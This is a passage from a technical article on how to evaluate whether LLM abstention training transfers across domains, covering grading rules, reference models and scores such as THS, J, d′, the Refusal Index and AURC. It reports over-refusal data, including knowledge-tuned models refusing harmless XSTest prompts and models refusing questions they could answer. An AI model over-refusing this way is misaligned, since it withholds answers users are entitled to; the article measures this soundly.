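Zhu and colleagues' results show why a copy tuned without refusals is a useful comparison. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 66.8% of questions correctly before tuning. A copy tuned on ordinary answers scored 55.0%, and its drop on Natural Questions was larger. The model tuned to refuse by the basic recipe scored 45.4% on TriviaQA. Abstention training therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by 21 points when measured from the starting model, but by only about 10 when measured from the copy. Ordinary fine-tuning may account for the rest. The copy also refused 6.9% of the questions without being trained to, so it needs a forced-answer pass too.

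You can sometimes separate refusals from changed answers without the copy. On Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft benchmark, the score on answerable questions fell from 49.1% for the untuned model to 22.7% for Trust-Align 3B. If refusals score zero, the untuned model's results on the same questions imply that about 24 of those 26 points come from questions Trust-Align refused, and only 2 from worse answers to questions it attempted. Only a forced-answer pass would show whether Trust-Align could still have answered the questions it refused.

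The right reference model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To measure discrimination, and so judge transfer, the evaluator should use the tuned model, because a refusal is well targeted only if that model would otherwise have been wrong. A company deciding whether to replace the old model should also use the starting model to count the answers that users will lose. The copy helps a developer tell whether the refusal labels or the fine-tuning itself caused a loss.

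### Grading the replies

Grading errors can make a model appear to refuse more often than it does. The most basic error is to count a reply as a refusal because the software found no answer in it. The model may have left out a closing tag or reached its length limit while reasoning. If this happens to 10% of replies in a new domain where questions are longer, a model that refuses 25% of questions in every domain will appear to refuse 35% there. The reward used to train MiMo-7B distinguishes the two cases by giving a refusal 0.1 points and deducting 0.2 for a reply from which no answer can be extracted. Evaluators should also separate them and report unreadable replies in their own column.

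Hedged answers also need a grading rule. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1981" contains an answer, and the grader in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* would mark it as correct or wrong. But the same grader must count any reply containing the word "UNKNOWN" as a refusal, even if the reply also contains an answer, so two replies that give the user the same information can end up in different cells.

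Detecting refusals by matching phrases, without reading the whole reply, is riskier. In one of its experiments, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used a classifier that flags phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately". This may be adequate for prompts designed to produce plain refusals, but it would count a correct answer as a refusal if it began "Unfortunately, the ship sank in 1912".

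For questions about images, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* labels each reply as mainly an answer or mainly a refusal, and separately records whether it mixes the two. Every main effect of training remained when the mixed replies were excluded. This easy check shows whether the conclusion depends on how the evaluator treats hedges.

A model may also reject a question's premise, for example by replying that a treaty was never signed. This is a good reply if the premise is false, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that models handle such questions inconsistently. But in a test of what the model knows, every question should have an answer. If the treaty was signed, the reply is a confident error and should be graded as wrong. Counting it as a refusal makes the model look more cautious than it is and hides a mistake that users would probably believe.

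Safety refusals are harder to separate, because they can use the same words as knowledge refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* trained three models on each kind of refusal and measured the effects on both. Safety training alone raised refusals on TriviaQA:

| | TriviaQA refusals, original | TriviaQA refusals, safety-tuned | Harmless prompts refused, original | Harmless prompts refused, knowledge-tuned |
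|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% | 41.9% | 82.8% | 68.6% |

Training to refuse unknown questions also made two of the three models refuse more harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. This may be because knowledge and safety refusals involve similar changes in the models' internal activity. For each kind of refusal, the researchers measured how that activity differed between prompts the models refused and similar prompts they answered. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

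When a model trained on trivia is tested on medicine, law or computer security, some of the extra refusals may be about risk rather than lack of knowledge. A forced-answer pass won't reliably identify them, because the model may keep refusing a request it treats as dangerous, and the usual rule would then count the question as one the model can't answer. The evaluator should first remove questions that could raise a safety concern, then put any remaining refusals that cite harm or policy in a separate column and compute *J* without them. Refusals that give no reason will stay ambiguous, so a sample of them is worth reading by hand.

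### Keeping the prompt the same in both domains

A model might refuse only when the prompt permits it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports that a model trained with that permission in half its prompts scored zero on unanswerable questions when the permission was removed.

In the same paper's main experiments, trained models scored between 74% and 97% on two sets of unanswerable questions, so the training method can produce refusals. The researchers conclude that refusal had not become a general skill, and they advise developers to explicitly permit refusal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

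The model stopped refusing, but it may still have been able to tell which questions were unanswerable. Removing the instruction may have raised the threshold for refusing so high that no amount of doubt was enough.

A test of transfer can mislead if the prompt changes along with the domain. An evaluator might use the training prompt for the in-domain questions and a benchmark's standard prompt, which doesn't give permission to refuse, for the new ones. The model above would then refuse in the first domain and answer everything in the second, and the evaluator would mistakenly report that abstention had failed to transfer. The evaluator could just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a more cautious prompt in the new domain produces more refusals there, which look like transfer.

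Both domains therefore need the same refusal instruction, worked examples and output format. The type of question should match too. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested transfer from MMLU to another multiple-choice exam, and from TriviaQA to another set of open-ended questions.

The same wording can still have different effects on different kinds of question. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to four-option questions, their models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, compared with 15–69% on the true/false problems. Relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C made little difference, so the cause was probably the kind of problem or the number of real options. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" hardly reduced how often the models chose that option. One model's output included an explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

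If two datasets can't share a prompt, the evaluator can run each dataset with both prompts and compare the domains under one prompt at a time. If a difference appears under only one prompt, the domain alone doesn't explain it.

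## Scoring a model that either answers or refuses

The two passes produce four counts for each test set. Published results usually reduce them to one score, and many of these scores can improve when a model refuses at random.

### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, so refusing can never raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this encourages developers to build models that guess, and gives the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models as an example. The older o4-mini had slightly higher overall accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% against 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and refused 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and refused 52%.

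A more recent comparison, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its published net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its other published figures imply the split below.

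| | Test | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37%* |

\* Includes partially correct answers.

Fable gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

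Accuracy when answering has the opposite weakness to overall accuracy, because a model can raise it by answering very little. If a model answers only the ten questions out of 1,000 that it is most confident about and gets them all right, it scores 100%, no matter how many of the other 990 it could have answered correctly.

The shares of correct, wrong and refused responses are not enough to calculate *J*. If gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered none of the SimpleQA questions it refused correctly, its *J* is 0.67. If it could have answered 46% of them correctly, the same share as among the questions it attempted, its *J* is 0. We would need a forced-answer pass to find out which is closer to the truth.

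Developers also report a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including refusals. This rate equals *f*, the share of unknown questions that the model answers, only if the model never refuses a question it knows. Each over-refusal adds to the denominator and lowers the rate. In the first worked example, the selective and mostly blanket models both have an *f* of 0.20, but their hallucination rates are 19% and 14%. The mostly blanket model looks better even though it refused 280 known questions and the selective model refused 40.

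Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the October 2026 page, 4%, but isn't among the top three by net score. It therefore can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly and must have refused or only partly answered about half. On an older version of the question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the small model MiniCPM5-1B. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The drop could come from greater knowledge, better-chosen refusals or simply more refusals, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

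### F-scores and penalties for wrong answers

The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answering. The harmonic mean is low if either of the two is low, so a model can't score well by answering almost nothing. With *Pc* for the share of all questions answered correctly:

- F-score = 2·*Pc* / (1 + coverage)

A penalty score instead subtracts something for each wrong answer. With *Pw* for the share of all questions answered wrongly, and a penalty *p*:

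- penalty score = *Pc* − *p·Pw*

Refusals score zero. Jackson and colleagues set *p* to 1 and multiply by 100, which gives the net score above. Wen and colleagues list the same quantity as effective reliability.

The table shows these scores for the three models from the first worked example and for a fourth that has the same knowledge but answers every question.

| | Answers everything | Selective | Blanket | Mostly blanket |
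|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 192 | 120 |
| Wrong, of 1,000 | 600 | 120 | 288 | 120 |
| Overall accuracy | 40% | 36% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy when answering | 40% | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 19% | 36% | 14% |
| F-score | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Penalty score, *p* = 1 | −0.20 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The F-score ranks the selective model first and penalises random refusal, but it penalises guessing very little. An extra answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F-score. On a hard set where a model scores 0.20, answering any question it has more than a 10% chance of getting right raises its score. Tuning a model to maximise the F-score would therefore produce one that answers many questions it will probably get wrong.

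A penalty score lets the developer choose how sure the model should be before it answers. Answering has a higher expected score than refusing if the chance of being correct is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 1 and 75% when *p* is 3. The reward that Kang and colleagues used in training has a break-even point of 60%, which corresponds to a *p* of 1.5.

For a test of transfer, the drawback is that random refusal can raise a penalty score. If a model refuses without regard to what it knows, then:

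- penalty score = coverage × (*a* − *p*·(1 − *a*))

When *p* is 1 and base accuracy is below 50%, the bracket is negative, so refusing more brings the score closer to zero. This is why the blanket model above scores better than the one that answers everything.

Suppose base accuracy is 0.7 in the training domain and 0.3 in a new one, and that tuning has only taught the model to refuse half of all questions at random. Its score falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in the training domain and rises from −0.40 to −0.20 in the new one. An evaluator who looked only at the new domain would see a clear improvement, although *J* is zero in both domains.

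Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 on their benchmark. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The model that refused most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

The score can also rise when a model becomes less cautious. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Since the net score rose, it must have gained more correct answers than wrong ones.

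Formulas with similar names can differ, so published scores are worth recomputing from the counts. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* defines its "weighted score" as *Pc* minus *p* times coverage and gives *p* as 0.2, but the weighted scores in its SimpleQA results match a *p* of 1. Coverage is the share of correct answers (*Pc*) plus the share of wrong answers (*Pw*), so with a *p* of 1 the score is −*Pw* and correct answers earn no credit. The best weighted score in those results, −0.04, went to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 93% of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

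### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

A penalty score is neutral towards random refusal if *p* equals *a*/(1 − *a*), because the bracket in the formula above is then zero. Zhu and colleagues in effect use this value of *p* in their Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), although they derive the score geometrically.

They plot each model as a point, with *Pc* on one axis and *Pw* on the other, and draw a line from the origin through the starting model. Every point on the line has the same ratio of correct to wrong answers as the starting model. Random refusal reduces both in proportion, so it moves a model along the line towards the origin. Better refusals remove more wrong answers than correct ones and move the model off the line. THS measures the distance from the line on a scale where a model that answers everything correctly scores 1. If *Pc₀* and *Pw₀* are the starting model's shares, the calculation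 reduces to:

- THS = *Pc* − *Pw* × (*Pc₀* / *Pw₀*)

If the starting model answers every question, *Pc₀* is its base accuracy *a* and *Pw₀* is 1 − *a*, so:

- THS = *Pc* − *Pw·a*/(1 − *a*)

If tuning changes which questions the model refuses but not the answers it would give, then *Pc* = *a·h* and *Pw* = (1 − *a*)·*f*. Substituting these:

- THS = *a·h* − *a·f* = *a·J*

The selective model has a THS of 0.28, the mostly blanket model 0.04 and the blanket model 0.

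Because *J* can't exceed 1, THS can't exceed *a* unless the model also learns new answers. A perfect abstainer scores 0.70 on a test set where it can answer 70% of the questions correctly and 0.30 where it can answer 30%. If a model's *J* is 0.5 on both sets, its THS falls from 0.35 to 0.15, which could be mistaken for a failure to transfer. Dividing each THS by *a* removes this effect and gives *J*.

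Zhu and colleagues argue for THS over earlier scores by constructing four models, each of which they consider better than the last. All four start from a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | 50 | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Honesty score | 0.80 | 0.794 | 1 | 1 |
| Truthful rate | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
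| Reliability | 0.55 | 0.548 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Accuracy when answering, as published | 0.80 | 0.778 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective reliability, as published | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Abstention accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention F1 | 0.80 | 0.762 | 1 | 1 |
| THS | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1 |

M2 gives as many correct answers as M1 and fewer wrong ones, yet every earlier score in the table ranks M1 higher. Several of those scores also rate M3, which refuses exactly the questions it would get wrong, the same as M4, which answers every question correctly. Average precision, the score Zhang and colleagues used for R-Tuning, also rates M3 and M4 the same.

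The comparison is weaker evidence against accuracy when answering and effective reliability than it appears, because its labels describe what the starting model knew. M1 answers only 30 of its 50 attempted questions correctly, so its accuracy when answering should be 0.60. The published figure is 0.80 because it also counts ten questions that the starting model got right but M1 gets wrong. With the actual answers, accuracy when answering is 0.60 for M1 and 0.67 for M2, and effective reliability is 0.10 for M1 and 0.15 for M2, so both scores rank M2 first. Effective reliability then equals THS for all four models, because the starting model's 50% accuracy makes the THS penalty exactly 1.

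The reliability score does have a flaw of its own. It uses the actual answers and still prefers M1, by a small margin.

M2 is more useful than M1, but it isn't necessarily better at choosing what to refuse. Suppose tuning didn't change the answers the models would give if they didn't refuse, so that M1 could correctly answer 10 of the questions it refuses and M2 could correctly answer 15. *J* is then 0.42 for M1 and 0.39 for M2, and M2 has the higher THS because it can answer more questions correctly. M3 and M4 also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and a score meant to measure only discrimination shouldn't favor M4 for that. *J* is undefined for M4 because it has no unknown questions.

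THS therefore mixes two things that an evaluator of transfer needs to keep apart. Consider a model that refuses at random after tuning has raised its base accuracy from *a* to *a′*. Measured against the starting model:

- THS = coverage × (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

The blanket refuser gets a THS of 0.10 when its coverage is 60% and base accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A model that forgets answers gets a negative THS in the same way. Zhu and colleagues take a negative score as a sign of severe over-refusal, but their copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct tuned on ordinary answers scored −0.22 on TriviaQA while refusing only 7% of the questions. Over-refusal would account for at most 7 of those 22 points, even if the model knew the answer to every question it refused.

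Setting *a* to the tuned model's own forced-answer accuracy removes this problem. THS then equals *a·J* whether or not tuning changed the answers.

### *J*, d′ and the choice of threshold

*J* doesn't depend on base accuracy and is zero for random refusal at any rate. But it does depend on the threshold. To see how much, imagine that a model has some level of confidence in each answer and answers when that level is above a threshold. Confidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the unknown questions and another of the same width for the known ones, centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. If the model knows 40% of the answers, raising the threshold has these effects:

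| Threshold | *h* | *f* | Refusals | Accuracy when answering | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.99 | 0.84 | 10% | 44% | 0.15 |
| Low | 0.93 | 0.50 | 33% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.77 | 0.23 | 55% | 69% | 0.55 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.07 | 76% | 83% | 0.43 |
| Very high | 0.16 | 0.01 | 93% | 94% | 0.15 |

The model's confidence is equally informative in every row, but *J* ranges from 0.15 to 0.55. A drop in *J* from 0.55 in the training domain to 0.15 in a new one may therefore mean that the model has lost most of its discrimination, or that it has kept all of it and now refuses far too often. A *J* of 0.15 with 93% refusals suggests a threshold problem but doesn't prove one.

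Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish faint signals from noise, offers a correction called d′ ("d-prime"):

- d′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The result is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. It is 1.5 in every row above and 0 for random refusal.

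This only works if both curves are normal and equally wide. The earlier example with three levels of doubt breaks this assumption, so moving the threshold there lowers d′ from 1.53 to 1.37, even though the model's doubt is as informative as before. An evaluator can test the assumption by running the model with several prompts that encourage different amounts of refusal. If d′ stays about the same while *h* and *f* change, d′ is a reasonable measure for comparing domains.

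d′ is infinite when *h* is 1 or *f* is 0, which can easily happen in a small test set. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count in each of the four cells before calculating *h* and *f*.

### The Refusal Index

The Refusal Index (RI), which *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* introduced in October 2025, also aims to measure discrimination at any threshold. Each question has some probability that the model will refuse it and some probability that the model will get it wrong if it has to answer. RI is the rank correlation between these two probabilities across questions. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

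Measuring these probabilities directly would require asking every question many times. The two-pass method estimates the correlation from one refusal decision and one forced answer per question:

1. Give each question two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty. Assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. (Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula. It concerns only how the ranks of the two scores are related, so the underlying probabilities can have any distribution.)
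2. Set a cut-off on the refusal score so that the share of questions above it equals the observed refusal rate.
3. Set a cut-off on the difficulty score so that the share above it equals the share of all questions the model gets wrong when forced to answer.
4. Find the *ρ* that best reproduces the four observed counts.
5. Convert it to a rank correlation with RI = (6/π)·arcsin(*ρ*/2).

In the earlier two-pass example, the model refused 450 of 1,000 questions and could not answer 610. If refusals were unrelated to difficulty, about 27% of all questions would be both refused and unknown. The actual share is 36%. A *ρ* of about 0.54 produces that share, and the RI is about 0.52, compared with a *J* of 0.36.

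The paper includes a short program for this calculation. The first input should be correct answers as a share of all questions, although the text misleadingly describes it as accuracy on attempted questions. In this example the right inputs are 0.30 for correct answers, 0.45 for refusals and 0.39 for forced-answer accuracy over the whole set. Entering 0.55, the accuracy on attempted questions, as the first number would give an RI close to 1.

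The researchers report results for 16 models on SimpleQA and for five of those models on four other datasets, one built from Wikipedia and three that supply misleading, conflicting or insufficient passages. On SimpleQA, RI ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ranking the models by RI often gave a different order than ranking them by overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of questions correctly and had an RI of 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 9% correctly but had an RI of 0.52.

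To test whether RI depends on the threshold, they ran models with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal and calculated each score's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

| Score | Average variation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal Index | 0.08 |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.19 |
| F-score | 0.21 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.29 |
| Weighted score | 0.46 |

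These averages don't match the values listed beside them for the four models, which average about 0.06 for RI and 0.14 for accuracy when answering. RI varies least by either calculation, although accuracy when answering varied less than RI for one of the four models.

This stability is the best evidence for RI's assumption. The Gaussian copula also fitted better on average than three alternatives, but this is weak evidence because once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a table of four counts has only one number left to fit, and any family of curves that runs from no association to perfect association can match it. RI did agree closely (a correlation of 0.85) with a score that uses 100 samples per question and doesn't rely on the copula.

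RI does worse at ranking models consistently. The researchers ranked models in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and the four other datasets) and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. RI scored 0.47, compared with 0.69 for accuracy when answering, 0.87 for overall accuracy and 0.90 for the F-score. Random rankings would score about 0.25.

The researchers respond that the other scores are consistent mainly because some models always know more or always refuse more. After they controlled for both accuracy and refusal rate, RI had the highest agreement, at 0.49, and the others fell to between 0.30 and 0.39. But when they controlled only for refusal rate, RI's agreement was 0.35 and the F-score's was 0.48.

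A *W* of 0.47 means that a model's rank on one dataset only moderately predicts its rank on another. Discrimination may vary with the material, which would be a reason to doubt easy transfer, or RI may be too noisy to rank models whose scores are close. Gemma-3-12B's estimate on SimpleQA is 0.25, which falls outside the published 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. Only about 5% of its replies were correct, so the estimate was based on few correct answers.

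Pooling easy and hard questions can also inflate RI. In the earlier pooled example, a model refused at random within an easy set and a hard set, so its *J* was 0 in each. Its RI on the combined set is about 0.40, higher than that of 12 of the 16 models scored on SimpleQA. Two of the paper's results come from mixtures. The datasets with conflicting and insufficient passages had no correct answers to grade against, so the researchers combined each with an equal number of Wikipedia questions. Part of the RI on those mixtures may reflect a difference in refusal rates between the two halves.

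### The scores side by side

The next table applies every score to the earlier example in which refusals rise from 25% to 45% because of harder questions, a moved threshold or random refusal. The model knows 30% of the answers in the harder domain and 70% in the other cases.

| Score | Training domain | Harder questions | Moved threshold | Random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 63% | 27% | 49% | 39% |
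| Accuracy when answering | 84% | 49% | 89% | 70% |
| F-score | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Penalty score, *p* = 1 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| THS | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| *J* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Refusal Index | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0 |

The first four scores are higher for the random refuser than for the model that discriminates well on harder questions, because they depend heavily on how much the model knows. THS is zero for random refusal but falls by more than half on the harder set. *J*, d′ and RI change little between the first two columns. *J* also stays the same after the threshold moves, but that is specific to this example.

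The harder domain here is simplified, because it contains more unknown questions but the model can recognise them just as easily. A real harder domain may contain many questions that the model partly knows, where its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *J* and d′ would then fall even if the model used its confidence exactly as it did in training. A comparison between domains is therefore more informative when the questions are similar in difficulty as well as in format.

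## Accuracy-coverage curves and ranking scores

*J* and d′ are both calculated from a model's refusals at one threshold. An evaluator who also knows the model's confidence in each answer can rank the questions by confidence and examine every threshold. Research on *selective prediction* takes this approach. A selective system produces an answer and a confidence score for every question, then gives only the answers that score above a threshold.

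### Ranking ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the evaluator lists them from most to least confident. The answers turn out to be right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Moving the cut-off down the list one question at a time gives:

| Coverage | Newest answer | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 100% |
| 20% | right | 100% |
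| 30% | right | 100% |
| 40% | wrong | 75% |
| 50% | right | 80% |
| 60% | wrong | 67% |
| 70% | right | 71% |
| 80% | wrong | 63% |
| 90% | wrong | 56% |
| 100% | wrong | 50% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the *accuracy-coverage curve*. Many papers instead plot the error rate, or risk, which gives the *risk-coverage curve*, the same curve upside down. The accuracy-coverage curve always ends at base accuracy, here 50%, and a random ranking would keep it near that level throughout.

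A deployer can read off the *coverage at a target accuracy*, which is the largest share of questions the model can answer while meeting the target. This coverage is 50% for a target accuracy of 80% and 30% for a target of 90%.

The ranking itself can be summarised by the fraction of pairs, each made up of one known and one unknown question, in which the known question ranks higher. There are 25 pairs here. The wrong answer in fourth place outranks two right ones, and the wrong answer in sixth place outranks one, so 22 pairs are in the correct order and the score is 22/25, or 0.88. This score is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it equals the area under a plot of *h* against *f* at every cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

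### Getting a ranking from a model that only answers or refuses

A model's choice to answer or refuse gives only two levels of confidence. If tied pairs count as half, the AUROC of those two levels is (1 + *J*)/2, so it provides no information beyond *J*. A finer ranking requires more information from the model.

One option is to ask each question repeatedly, with refusal permitted, and rank questions by how often the model refuses. This works with any model that samples its replies, but asking 1,000 questions ten times each takes 10,000 replies and gives only eleven possible refusal rates. Most questions will tie if the model nearly always makes the same decision each time it sees a question. Refusal should be permitted because forced answers don't show whether training taught the model when to refuse. Disagreement among them is often a good sign of error, but the model may not have learned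 to use that information when deciding whether to refuse.

If a model was trained with R-Tuning's appended verdict, the evaluator can rank its answers with less computation by reading the probability of "I am sure" after each one. This takes one short extra step per question and requires access to the model's token probabilities. It doesn't work on a model trained with the replacement variant.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained models with an adjustable refusal threshold. In the training data, they put a special marker at the start of every refusal and a different one at the start of every answer. Given a question, the tuned model first assigns a probability to the refusal marker, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be before the model refuses. With one version of Llama 3 8B, they could get more correct refusals at the expense of more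 false ones, or the reverse, without retraining.

The marker has to be part of training, so an evaluator can't add it to a finished model. It makes a refusal likely but not certain, so someone still has to check the text. The main test set measured whether the model refused requests that were incomplete, unsafe or otherwise unsuitable, not whether it knew the answer. The experiment therefore shows good control over the refusal rate, but not how well the marker's probability separates known from unknown questions.

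Graded prompts work on almost any model. The evaluator runs the test with several prompts, from permissive to very cautious, and ranks each question by how cautious the prompt must be before the model refuses. Five prompts require five runs and give six levels. The ranking fails if the model refuses a question under one prompt but answers it under a more cautious one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that small changes to the examples in a prompt can outweigh the effect a researcher wants to measure.

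Abstention training may also make coverage hard to adjust. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and penalises errors. They trained versions with refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than five percentage points between the versions.

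When no ranking is available, the evaluator can still compare methods at *matched coverage*. The abstention-trained model is a single point on the plot, while a competing system with an adjustable cut-off is a curve. The evaluator sets that cut-off to give the same coverage and compares the error rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with R-Tuning, whose answers were wrong 29.0% of the time on average. When the starting model withheld the answers on which its samples disagreed most, it was wrong 23.6% of the time at the same coverage.

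TruthRL had a lower error rate than the starting model, 26.9% against 31.3%. But the starting model had been wrong on about 84% of the questions each system withheld, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, not from better choices about which questions to refuse.

The evaluator can also add a confidence score to an abstention-trained model, but this gives the curve only up to the model's own coverage, because refused questions have no answers to rank. To complete the curve, the evaluator can get answers to the refused questions in a forced-answer pass, then rank them all below the questions the model chose to answer, ordering each group by confidence. This ranking preserves the model's own split between answered and refused questions.

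### AURC and AUGRC

The most common summary of a risk-coverage curve is the area under it, or AURC. It is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten questions above, it is 0.24.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) recommended AURC over AUROC for image classifiers because AUROC can improve when a method makes the classifier worse. If training causes new errors that are easy to detect, AUROC goes up even though the classifier gives fewer correct answers, while AURC counts the new errors.

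*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) found that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at the top of the confidence ranking raises the error rate at every level of coverage, and most where the model has answered few questions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou et al., 2025) derived the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of questions with lower confidence than the error. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.7, and one with higher confidence than 99% of the answers has a weight of 4.6.

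This can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example with two rankings of ten questions. Ranking A has one error, then seven right answers, then two errors. Ranking B has three right answers, then three errors, then three right answers, then one error.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.17 |

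A is more accurate and has the higher AUROC, but B has the better AURC because its first error comes later in the confidence ranking. Traub and colleagues found this with two methods on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where the most confident errors were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled images. A mistake in a question set's answer key could distort AURC in the same way.

Their alternative, in the last row, is AUGRC, the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve. At each coverage level, it divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, not by the number answered. An error's contribution then falls by the same amount with every step down the ranking. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six image datasets.

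AUGRC depends only on AUROC and base accuracy. To see why, draw two questions at random and use the confidence of the second as the cut-off. AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and still clears it. Both questions are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)², and the first then has the higher confidence half the time. The first is wrong and the second right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the first ranks higher in a share 1 − AUROC of those cases. Adding the two gives the published formula:

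- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·*a*·(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

Suppose AUROC is 0.8 in both domains and base accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4. AUGRC rises from 0.042 + 0.045 = 0.087 to 0.048 + 0.180 = 0.228. The score is more than twice as bad, although the model ranks its answers equally well. Almost all of the increase comes from the second term, which would remain even if the ranking were perfect.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports such a gap for an untrained Llama model, whose AUGRC is 0.378 on HotpotQA and 0.085 on TriviaQA. A random ranking's AUGRC is half the error rate, so unless the model ranked its HotpotQA answers worse than randomly, it got at least 76% of them wrong. With that many errors, even a perfect ranking would have an AUGRC of 0.286, more than three times the TriviaQA score, so most of the gap comes from HotpotQA being harder for the model.

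### Average precision, and why AUROC travels better

*Average precision* is the mean of the accuracies measured from the top of the ranking down to each right answer. In the first example, the right answers are in places 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 71%, and average precision is 0.90.

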